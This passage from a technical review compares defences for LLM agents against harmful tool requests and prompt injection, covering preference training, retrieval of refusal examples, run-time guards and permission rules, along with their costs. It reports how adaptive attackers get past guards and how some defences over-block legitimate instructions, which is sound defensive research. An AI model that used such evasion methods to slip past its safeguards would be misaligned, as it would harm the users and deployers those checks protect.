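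Halloran tested some other explanations. None of ten versions of the DPO loss beat the standard version's 31% on Llama-3.2-1B. Extending the 14-billion-parameter model's training to 90 passes through the data brought little further improvement. But the study reports no tests of other learning rates.

### Whether retrieval explains the gain

Halloran tested whether the rejected examples matter by comparing RAG-Pref with ordinary RAG, which retrieves only preferred examples. RAG-Pref produced 2.8 times as many refusals on average. Ordinary RAG made Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller DeepSeek model refuse less often than they did with no defence.

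The comparison shows that adding rejected examples helps, but the baseline is weak. In the 2025 version, ordinary RAG retrieved only benign requests and told the model to follow them as closely as possible. A model given only examples of compliance may well comply with harmful requests too.

A stronger baseline would be a prompt that tells the model to refuse requests that could expose private files, or one that includes the same few harmful examples every time. Neither version reports such a test, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the nearest examples and how much from mentioning attacks at all. OPAD uses a written principle, but it also changes the token probabilities, so its results don't isolate the effect of the written instruction.

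Halloran also offers a theoretical argument based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the request, $Y$ the response, and $Z^w$ and $Z^l$ the retrieved preferred and rejected examples. A standard identity gives:

$$I(Y;Z^w,Z^l\mid X)=I(Y;Z^w\mid X)+I(Y;Z^l\mid X,Z^w)$$

The left side is the information that all the examples provide about the response. The last term, which Halloran calls "contrastive information", is the part that the rejected examples add. Mutual information is never negative, so on average the rejected examples cannot make the response more uncertain.

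This does not guarantee more safety, because the theorem is about how certain the response is, not which response it is. If a model refuses a request half the time, the added examples can reduce its uncertainty to zero by making it either always refuse or always comply.

The theorem is also less informative than it appears, because every term in the equation is zero when the database is fixed. The request $X$ then determines which examples the software retrieves, so $Z^w$ and $Z^l$ are known once $X$ is known. The examples can still change the model's behaviour, but the equation does not measure that change.

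Halloran estimates that contrastive information makes up about 30% of the total on two chatbot benchmarks. The estimate comes from comparing how predictable the model's text is under different prompts, and it does not cover harmful requests.

### What happens to benign requests

The 2026 version does not report how often the models refuse benign tool requests, but Halloran tested this in the 2025 version with 171 such requests. In every setting, including DPO and RAG-Pref together, the models had "near perfect" strict acceptance rates, meaning they almost never refused a request in any of the ten answers.

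That is encouraging, but the scoring made a good result more likely. Halloran chose a judging procedure on the condition that it label every answer to the benign test requests as an acceptance. After a classifier labelled the answers, a second model reconsidered only those labelled as refusals of benign requests or acceptances of harmful ones, so rechecking could only improve the score. All the methods had the same advantage, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

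An acceptance also doesn't mean that the agent called the right tool or completed the task.

The benign requests may have been easy to tell from the harmful ones as well. Claude wrote the benign requests from ordinary uses of each tool, while GPT-4o wrote the harmful ones from security flaws, so the two sets may differ in style as well as purpose. A harder test would include legitimate requests that resemble attacks. For example, a system administrator may have a good reason to search logs for exposed passwords, and it may be impossible to tell from the wording alone whether the person asking is authorised.

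The benign tests also came before Halloran added SafeDPO and OPAD, so there is no over-refusal figure for the combination that raised Llama-3.2-1B to 88%. This gap is significant because Kim and colleagues themselves note that SafeDPO's strict safety makes models more conservative.

The 2026 version tests general usefulness in chat, where RAG-Pref usually improved the scores. For those tests, however, Halloran filled the databases with examples of good and bad chatbot answers, so the results don't show how an agent handles everyday work when every prompt also contains examples of attacks. The code and data for *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* are public, so other researchers could test this.

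### Familiar attacks and small models

The 115 test requests come from the same catalogue, GPT-4o procedure and ten file functions as the 1,035 harmful training requests. Similar flaws recur in such catalogues, so many test requests probably closely resemble one in the training set. Both DPO and RAG-Pref can benefit from this similarity, but RAG-Pref is especially suited to it because it retrieves the most similar training requests and gives them to the model.

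The evidence for RAG-Pref's advantage is therefore strongest for variations on known attacks. That is still useful to a company that records attacks on its agents, because it could add a new attack to the database without retraining. In Halloran's tests, preparing the whole database took seconds, compared with hours for DPO.

Halloran did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew how RAG-Pref worked could reword a request until the nearest rejected examples no longer seemed relevant, or try to make the model ignore the examples. DPO has no database to evade, but it refused so few attacks here that an attacker would have little need to adapt.

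All five models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Zhu and colleagues found that OPAD helped most with mid-sized models, which could follow a principle but often failed to, and helped less with larger models that already followed instructions well. RAG-Pref may behave differently, since a more capable model might make better use of the examples, though it might also refuse most of these requests without them.

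## How the defences compare across benchmarks and against persistent attackers

In Halloran's comparison, the attacker was the user and never reworded a request. Most other side-by-side tests concern prompt injection, and some let the attacker keep trying new wordings. Few of these tests include a preference-trained agent, and those that do often use a different base model for it than for the other agents.

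### Open-ended tasks

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a plan that changes along the way. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. In the December bill task, for example, a defence can predict both tool calls before the agent opens anything.

AgentDyn has 60 tasks involving shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, and in all of them the agent has to revise its plan as it goes. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, like a checkout page telling a customer to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail.

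Li and colleagues combined these tasks with attacker goals to make 560 test cases, all with the same attack wording. They concentrated on slightly older models because that wording was probably in the training data of many newer ones. The table shows their results for GPT-4o, and for Llama 3.3 70B with and without the training that produced Meta-SecAlign.

| Defence | Type | Agent model | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
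|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwich | Safety prompt | GPT-4o | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Safety prompt | GPT-4o | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Trained guard | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Trained guard | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Trained guard | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progent | Tool permissions | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
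| DRIFT | Plan with run-time checks | GPT-4o | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None | – | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Preference training | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

The two prompts left the agent about as useful as before but stopped few attacks. PIGuard and ProtectAI stopped nearly all of them, mostly because they failed to distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones and removed both. PromptGuard 2 did not impair the agent when there was no attack, but during an attack it discarded the tool's whole output, including the parts the agent needed. CaMeL, which sets its program before the agent has read anything, completed no tasks.

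Meta-SecAlign has the best balance of utility and security in the table, and Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical strategy. But the GPT-4o rows use a different model as well as different defences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Training raised the base model's utility from 10.0% to 55.0% but lowered the attack success rate by only 2.9 percentage points.

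Both changes are hard to interpret. The base model failed nine in ten tasks with no attack present, so it may also have failed at many of the attacker's tasks. If so, its 11.9% makes it look safer than it is, and training improved security more than the small drop suggests.

The gain in utility may come mainly from better-formatted tool calls and have little to do with security. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain on AgentDojo. The base Llama model often wrote slightly malformed tool calls, for example without a closing brace, which the software could not run. Meta-SecAlign's training made the formatting more consistent. A base model that already writes valid calls would have less to gain.

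### A guard and a safety prompt on six models

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a run-time guard with safety instructions in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. About 31% contain a deliberately introduced problem, such as a prompt injection, an error message or missing data. An agent passes if its answer is right and its tool calls match an expected sequence.

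Before each tool call, the guard runs three prompted checks for invalid arguments, necessary tools that the agent skipped, and redundant or irrelevant calls. If a check fails, the agent receives feedback and can revise the call up to twice.

The guard raised the scores of all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and beat the safety instructions on every one. The instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but barely changed those of the strongest models, with Claude Opus 4.5 gaining 0.4 points and GPT-5.2 Pro losing 0.3.

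Naik and colleagues measured the guard's errors only with Claude Opus 4.5. The guard turned 30 of 151 failures into successes, a recovery rate of 19.9%, and 2 of 429 successes into failures, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These are good results, but most of the original failures were ordinary mistakes with tools. The paper gives no separate attack success rate for prompt injections, so this is only weak evidence of how well the guard handles hostile text.

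The test may also favour the guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, judged the agents and powered the guard, so the guard and the judge may have applied the same standard for a correct call. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the benchmark.

### Attacks made for the defence

A fixed list of attacks doesn't let an attacker adapt to a defence. *AutoDojo* generates new injections for each combination of agent and defence, using only the success rate of each attempt as feedback. It covers ten defences, none of which is a preference-trained agent.

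With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the generated attacks succeeded. For DataFilter, a fine-tuned model that removes injected text, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% on fixed attacks to 33.4% on generated ones. DRIFT's rate rose less, from 2.6% to 6.4%.

On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard reduced clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. In the banking tasks, they succeeded 13.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did against the same model with no guard.

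A weak defence can also look effective when the base model already resists the attacks. The fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence appears to work on that model.

How well a filter works also depends on how much of the task the user specifies. A request to change an address specifies everything if it includes the new address. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the payee and amount to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the action itself to outside text. When the agent has to take instructions from outside text, a malicious instruction can pass for ordinary data. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and 54.2% where the user had left the action open. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but other filters showed the same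 pattern.

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, focused on requests of this kind and ran every defence on the same GPT-4o-mini agent, so differences between base models do not affect the comparison. They wrote 320 attacks to fit the tasks around them. Without a defence, 28.8% of the attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 92.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. Marking outside text with delimiters did not help, since 34.7% of attacks then succeeded. MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls, cut attack success to 1.6%. However, the agent then completed only 65.0% of its tasks without an attack and 10.9% under attack.

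ARGUS, a guard tested by its own developers, traces each value in a proposed action back to the text that supports it, and blocks the action if trustworthy text alone would not justify it. With ARGUS, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time and clean utility was 87.5%. When people who knew the whole design rewrote the attacks, the success rate rose to 5.9%. The small rise is encouraging, but each final rewrite was tried only once.

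### A trained agent and a guard under the same attack

AttriGuard's tests include a direct comparison of a preference-trained agent and a training-free guard against prompt injection. Before each tool call, AttriGuard reruns the agent from the same point in its history, after a language model has reworded the outside text so that it describes instructions instead of giving them. If the proposed call disappears or changes in a way that matters in this second run, AttriGuard blocks it. For the altered bill, the agent should still propose the payment that the user asked for in the second run, but not the payment to the attacker.

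He, Zhu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the base for both defences. Two fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 22.1% and 18.8% of the time with no defence, 0.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and never against AttriGuard. Clean utility was 59.8% with no defence, 78.3% with Meta-SecAlign and about 54% with AttriGuard. The agent trained with Meta-SecAlign was therefore far more useful than the one guarded by AttriGuard and almost as secure against these attacks.

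The order reversed on the smaller Llama 3 8B. SecAlign, the earlier training method, lowered utility from 35.3% to 23.5%, while AttriGuard lowered it only to 32.4%. Both stopped every fixed attack.

The researchers then let an attacker make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence and received feedback after every attempt. PromptArmor, in the table, is a general-purpose model prompted to delete injected instructions.

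| Defence | Agent model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack, within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 29.5% |
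| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The defences score almost the same on fixed attacks. MELON has a perfect score there but the worst result in the table against persistent attackers. On the same base model, Meta-SecAlign did better than two of the three guards but worse than AttriGuard. Meta-SecAlign was broken in 15 cases and AttriGuard in 6, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

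AttriGuard's lead also depends on the attacker's goal. Every successful attack on it aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website, which can look like a reasonable step in many tasks. Its score would have been worse if the test had included more goals like that. On Gemini, when the limit was raised to 500 attempts, no more attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, but the attack success rate against MELON rose to 90.2%.

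### Training against stronger attacks

Attacks on Meta-SecAlign can succeed more than 24.6% of the time. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same attack method with a limit of 800 attempts and succeeded in 78.8% of AgentDojo cases. They attribute this to the weak attacks used in Meta-SecAlign's training and to its use of the DPO loss. Two of them had also worked on Meta-SecAlign.

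In DPO, the frozen reference model reads the same attacked input and is vulnerable to it, so the loss ties the new model to insecure behaviour. SecPO gives the reference model the clean input instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]\right)$$

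Here $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the injection and $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the same input without it. The other symbols have the same meanings as in DPO. Suppose an injection moves the reference model's log-odds by 20 towards the attacker's response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, SecPO's scaled margin starts at −2 and the pair's weight starts at 0.88. A pair on which the injection has no effect starts with a weight of 0.5, as every pair does in DPO, so training concentrates on the attacks that work.

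Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained on attacks that a program had strengthened over up to 240 attempts. Attacks succeeded against their final model, based on Qwen3.6-27B, in 8.8% of cases within 800 attempts. Meta-SecAlign uses a different base model, so the method can't be credited with the whole improvement. Changing the loss, which is a cleaner comparison, cut attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

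Training an agent on more successful attacks does not always make it safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that generate training attacks. The first program's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time against a small Qwen model, and the second's 33.39%. Yet the strongest unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time after the agent was trained on the first program's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on the second's. The first program had mostly reworded the same few strategies.

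PIPETTE trains the agent with reinforcement learning and self-distillation (learning from its own outputs) rather than preference pairs, and it rewards varied strategies. On AgentDojo, repeated adaptive attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases across three models after this training. Without attacks, the trained agents' utility stayed close to that of the untrained agents.

### Why repeated attempts change the ranking

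Suppose that each attempt on an agent has the same chance of success, $p$, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 6.6% and 25 attempts, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is $1-0.934^{25}$, or about 82%, so a defence that stops more than 93% of single attacks would probably fail against someone who sends 25 emails.

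The 6.6% comes from a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026). It implements 13 tasks and 12 tools in working code but replaces the language model with a formula for how often a model obeys an injection. The table shows how often an attack caused an unauthorised action. A "compromised model" always obeys the attacker.

| Defence | One try | Up to 25 tries | Compromised model |
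|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety prompt | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 53% | 85% | 92% |
| Task-bound permission rules | 4% | 8% | 23% |

The detector and the task-bound rules look almost equally effective after one attack attempt, but after 25 the detector has failed completely, while the rules are nearly as effective as before. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that the simulated attacker grows stronger and the guards weaken with each attempt. Without that assumption, the detector's failure rate would reach 82% instead of 100%.

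The rules behave differently because their failures all come from one task. They limit each tool call to what the user's task requires, which left this attacker no opening in 12 of the 13 tasks. In the remaining task, the rules allow the agent to write a report, and an attacker can make it write a false one. More attempts therefore cannot raise the success rate above one task in 13, or 7.7%. If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed about 66% of the time.

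The researchers then ran two real Qwen models on the same tasks, and the results did not support their assumption about the detector. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, spotlighting and the detector together let through 10% of attacks, which the researchers extrapolate to 38% over ten tries. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the combination let through none of 156 attacks, while the task-bound rules let through 7.7%. However, the attacks were fixed and did not adapt to the detector. The zero result would also fit a true failure rate of 2%, which would give an attacker about a 40% chance of at least one success in 25 independent tries.

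Leading models also resist repeated attacks better than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the last two would be 38% and 99%. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where independence would give 38%.

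This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, a 6.6% average could mean that attacks always succeed in 6.6% of situations and never in the rest, so 25 tries would still succeed in only 6.6% of them. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can exceed the rate the formula predicts. AttriGuard's 6.6% on Gemini already allows for 200 attempts by such an attacker, so it is a far stronger result than 6.6% on a single try.

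Even a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that a defence would stop a better attacker. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. He thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against any deployment where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

Precise fixed rules are the obvious protection for irreversible actions. Of 33 effective attack variants in the simulation, a list of allowed tools would have admitted 27, simple checks on the values passed to each tool would have admitted 18, and task-bound rules would have admitted only one. Human approval did not replace fixed rules, because without them a compromised model kept sending requests until the simulated reviewer approved a severe action. This happened in every run unless the software capped the number of requests.

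The agent also still completed 98% of its legitimate tasks under the simulated rules. But Aljumaily and colleagues wrote both the tasks and the rules, so they knew what each task would need. Progent has to work out its permissions from the user's request and update them as the agent works. *AutoDojo* reports that this lowered utility by at most seven points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn's longer tasks, Progent's errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

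## What each approach costs in computation

Training uses most of its computation at the start, while most guards add computation to every use, so a fair comparison must account for how heavily people use the agent.

### The break-even volume

The total cost of a safety method is the cost of preparing it plus the cost of every use:

$$C(n)=F+nv$$

Here $F$ is the cost of preparation, $n$ is the number of uses and $v$ is the cost of one use, including the agent's own work. Training has a high $F$, but its $v$ is just the ordinary cost of running the model. A guard usually has a low $F$ and a higher $v$. The two totals are equal at the break-even volume:

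$$n^*=\frac{F_{\text{train}}-F_{\text{guard}}}{v_{\text{guard}}-v_{\text{train}}}$$

The guard uses less total computation than training only below this volume. A guard that adds almost no computation to each use, such as a list of approved payees, makes the fraction's denominator so small that the agent may never reach this volume.

### DPO and RAG-Pref on one processor

In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Halloran (2026) measured both kinds of computation for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The paper is another version of the study that compared DPO with RAG-Pref, which adds retrieved examples to the prompt. Every method ran on a single L40S, an Nvidia data-centre processor with 48 GB of memory, so computation can be measured in hours on that processor. In each test run, the model responded to the 115 harmful requests in the test set.

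| Method | Preparation | One test run | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
| RAG-Pref | 0.0017 hours (about 6 seconds) | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | None | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

Training therefore pays for itself after:

$$n^*=\frac{13.3-0.0017}{1.8-1.4}\approx 33\text{ test runs}$$

That is about 3,800 responses if each timed run produced one response per request, or about 38,000 if each produced ten, as the refusal tests did. Halloran does not state which.

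Rounding adds more uncertainty, because the break-even point depends on a small difference between two rounded numbers. The reported 1.4 hours could be anything from 1.35 to 1.45, and the 1.8 hours anything from 1.75 to 1.85. The true difference is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5 hours, which puts the break-even point between 27 and 44 runs.

Processor time is a more useful measure here because it doesn't depend on the number of responses. Thirty-three runs of the trained model take about 46 hours, so on this hardware, its total processor time, including training, would match RAG-Pref's after about two days of continuous use. It would match OPAD's after 3.3 runs, or less than five hours.

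The result could differ in real use, since the timed requests were all harmful. Refusals are usually short, and RAG-Pref refused many more requests than DPO did. Its extra computation may therefore be greater when most requests are legitimate, in which case DPO would need fewer requests to make up for the computation used in training.

Memory use probably explains much of the difference in speed. The memory figures must exclude the model itself, because its 14 billion weights take up about 28 GB at the usual 16 bits each. If the figures are per request, as Halloran implies, the remaining 20 GB could hold about 15 requests at once with DPO, 11 with RAG-Pref and two with OPAD. OPAD needs so much memory because it keeps three sets of token probabilities at every step.

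The reported training time is hard to scale to datasets of other sizes because the paper gives two different counts of training pairs. The description of the data implies 2,070 pairs, while the timing comparison gives 4,410. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, training on 10,000 pairs would take about 64 hours based on the first count and 30 hours based on the second.

### Equal cost is not equal value

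The break-even volume does not account for the difference in protection between the two methods. On this model, DPO raised the refusal rate from 16% to 18%, and RAG-Pref raised it from 16% to 64%. At the break-even point, each method has used about 60 processor-hours. If the model has responded to 3,800 harmful requests by then, DPO has produced about 76 more refusals than the undefended model would have, and RAG-Pref about 1,800 more.

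A developer could instead compare the computation used per additional refusal. RAG-Pref's gain is 24 times as large as DPO's, so training would need 24 times as many uses, or about 800 test runs, to match RAG-Pref on this measure. Even then, the trained model would fail to refuse 82% of harmful requests. DPO's two-point gain may also be due to chance, in which case training would not become more efficient than RAG-Pref at any number of uses.

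Using both methods takes 13.3 hours at the start and 1.8 hours per run, and it raised this model's refusal rate only to 68%. A developer would have little reason to train with DPO here. Training can be much more effective, however, and if it protected as well as AgentAlign does, the break-even volume would be a fairer guide to whether it is worthwhile.

### The price of a debate

MADRA, in which language models debate household hazards, needs no training but requires substantial computation per use. With three debaters, a critic and an average of 0.73 rounds of revision, a debate takes about seven model calls. A complex instruction uses roughly 5,000 tokens, which Wang and colleagues estimate cost about $0.05 with GPT-4o or $0.0025 with GPT-4o-mini.

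These prices allow a rough comparison with the 13.3 hours of DPO training. Let $p$ be the price in dollars of renting the processor for an hour. Training then costs as much as this many MADRA checks:

$$\frac{13.3p}{0.05}=266p\quad\text{with GPT-4o,}\qquad\frac{13.3p}{0.0025}=5{,}320p\quad\text{with GPT-4o-mini}$$

If an hour cost $1, for example, the break-even volume would be 266 checks with the larger model and 5,320 with the smaller one. At $2 an hour, both numbers would double. This calculation compares only costs, because the figures come from different studies and the methods address different dangers. The DPO model learned to refuse attacks on files, while MADRA looks for dangers such as an egg in a microwave.

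Safe-Align is a closer match because it also makes household agents safer. Its preference training took about four card-hours on consumer graphics cards. At $1 per card-hour, that costs as much as 80 checks with GPT-4o or 1,600 with GPT-4o-mini. One household robot that received 20 instructions a day would take 80 days to reach 1,600 checks. The break-even volume counts uses across all copies of the agent, so a thousand robots sharing the trained model would reach it in about two hours.

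MADRA also keeps its cost down by checking each instruction only once. If an agent made 20 tool calls per task and a similar debate preceded each call, the debates would cost $1.00 per task with GPT-4o or $0.05 with GPT-4o-mini.

Using a smaller model is the obvious way to reduce the computation a guard needs. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, suggest this for ProvenanceGuard, which checks every tool call in three stages, covering the choice of tool, the values passed to it and the interpretation of the user's request. But a guard that uses a smaller model may also make more mistakes. MADRA's teams with GPT-4o-mini as a debater wrongly rejected between 5.8% and 35.8% of the safe instructions in SafeAware-VH, depending on which model acted as critic.

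As another solution, Wang and colleagues propose training a smaller, faster model on records of the debates. That would replace much of the computation per use with one-time training and turn MADRA into a trained guard.

### Training hours for larger models

Reported training times vary widely. The most expensive run in the table used about 70 times as many processor-hours as the cheapest ones.

| Trained model | Hardware | Time | Processor-hours |
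|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Align household planner, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 4 consumer cards | About 1 hour | About 4 |
| Meta-SecAlign, 8 billion | 8 H100s | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 4 |
| StepGuard, a separate guard, 4 billion | 4 data-centre processors | About 2 hours | About 8 |
| DPO in Halloran's test, 14 billion | 1 L40S | 13.3 hours | 13.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70 billion | 8 H200s | 7 hours | 56 |
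| SecPO, 27 billion, with existing attacks | 8 H200s | 7 hours | 56 |
| SecPO, 8 billion, with newly generated attacks | 16 H200s | 18 hours | 288 |

Processor-hours are only a rough guide to price, because an H200 costs more to rent than a consumer card and does more work in an hour.

Training even the 70-billion-parameter model took little computation compared with running it. The finished model needs four large data-centre processors to run, according to the Meta-SecAlign paper by Chen and colleagues, so its 56 processor-hours of training equal about 14 hours of continuous use.

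AttriGuard can be compared with Meta-SecAlign because its developers tested it on the same base model. If rerunning the agent before every tool call doubles the agent's computation, then after 14 hours AttriGuard's extra cost would match the cost of training Meta-SecAlign. This estimate excludes the extra model that rewords outside text for AttriGuard and price differences between processors. AttriGuard also did better against persistent attackers, which may justify its higher running cost for some developers.

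Training against strong attacks takes far more computation, because a program has to find those attacks first. For SecPO, Chen and colleagues made up to 240 attempts to strengthen each of 19,157 training attacks, or up to about 4.6 million in total. Two commercial models wrote and scored the attempts, and their fees come on top of the 288 processor-hours. Gradient-based methods, the main alternative they considered, take about a minute of processor time per example even at their fastest, so generating the attacks alone would have taken about 320 processor-hours for one pass through the data.

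Other developers don't have to repeat this search, because Chen and colleagues released the strengthened attacks. They also reused the attacks to train the 27-billion-parameter model, which took 56 processor-hours. On an instruction-following test, the strongest attacks succeeded against that model 13.3% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the smaller model trained on newly generated attacks. Reusing attacks seems to make a model only slightly less secure, although the two models differ in more than their training data.

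### Data, trial runs and evaluation

Published training times usually leave out the work of making the data. In Halloran's study, GPT-4o examined about 30 security flaws for every usable attack, and Halloran checked some of the attacks and all the benign examples by hand. DPO and RAG-Pref both need these examples, so this work doesn't affect the break-even volume between them. It does count against both when they are compared with MADRA or a fixed rule, since neither needs a set of labelled attacks.

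Trial runs can take more computing time than the final one. Halloran's experiment with 90 passes through the data, instead of the usual 15, would have taken about 80 hours if each pass took the same time. Adding those hours to the preparation time would raise the break-even point from 33 test runs to about 233.

However, Halloran found that training converged well within the original 15 passes, so a developer who knew this in advance could stop earlier. Five passes, for example, would take about 4.4 hours and lower the break-even point to 11 runs.

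Meta-SecAlign stores what the model has learned in an adapter, and a developer can scale down the adapter's effect without further training. This recovers a little usefulness but makes the model less secure. Changing the learning rate requires a new training run.

Evaluation adds a similar amount of computing time to both approaches. RAG-Pref takes six seconds to prepare, but a careful developer would also run the 1.8-hour test before using it. Adding one test run to each method's preparation changes the break-even point only from 33 runs to 32.

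Testing against persistent attackers costs more but has become affordable. The SecPO researchers' attack program can make 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200. A developer has to repeat that test whenever the agent or its guard changes significantly.

SecPO also raised the attacker's average cost per successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. The second figure comes from only seven successes, but it suggests that even an imperfect defence may discourage attackers who have little to gain.

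### Retraining for each new model

A preference-trained agent loses its protection when the developer replaces the underlying model, so the developer has to repeat the training. If the developer changes models every three months, training has to break even within that time. At 1,000 requests a month, an agent would handle 3,000 requests before each change, which is below the lower break-even estimate of 3,800. At 10,000 requests a month, it would pass 3,800 in less than two weeks.

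The new model may also need new data. Meta-SecAlign trains each model on its own responses, so its 19,157 pairs require about 38,000 new responses for every base model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) also uses the model's own responses when training chatbots to resist jailbreaks, because responses from other sources often differ in tone or structure. In both cases the model writes the responses automatically, which adds mostly processor time rather than human labour.

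A change of policy can also require retraining. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* that methods trained to balance several objectives often need computationally intensive retraining when a developer adds an objective or changes the balance. Their alternative, CAGE, leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its token probabilities as it generates text. A separate reward model for each objective scores the possible next tokens, and a solver then sets how much influence each objective gets. CAGE therefore avoids retraining but adds computation to each response, and the amount grows with the number of objectives and the length of the response.

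### Longer prompts

Retrieval guards add computation while the agent runs, because each retrieved example makes the prompt longer. RAG-Pref added four examples to each prompt in the safety tests. If these total 1,000 tokens and stay in the prompt throughout a task that takes 20 model calls, the model processes 20,000 extra tokens, four times as many as MADRA uses for a complete debate.

Input tokens usually take less computation than generated ones, and software can often reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt at the next step. This reuse helps more within a task than between tasks, because RAG-Pref puts the examples in the system prompt and chooses new ones for each request. Halloran timed single responses rather than whole tasks, so the 1.8-hour figure doesn't show how the computation adds up for a working agent.

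Trained agents may also use longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, they repeated the user's request after the tool results, as in the sandwich prompt, because this improved both security and utility. Meta-SecAlign's best-known results therefore come from a system that used a few extra tokens at each step.

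## Whether protection carries over to new tasks and survives further training

A defence that works when a developer installs it may later face four kinds of change. The agent may get new tasks or new tools, the developer may adopt a new safety policy, or someone may train the agent further. For example, an agent that pays bills might start handling refunds, connect to a second bank, need approval for large payments under a new rule, or receive extra training in bookkeeping.

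### New tasks

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested DPO on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another, the evaluator, scores each finished trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. For example, one user asks to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying what the new dose should be. Refusing can also be unsafe, as in a task that asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building.

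Plaut made the training data by running 27 models on every task. When two trajectories for the same task differed by at least two points in safety, the safer one became the preferred response. Plaut built a second dataset in the same way, ranking trajectories by helpfulness. Each dataset had between 10,000 and 13,400 pairs. Plaut then trained adapters for four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

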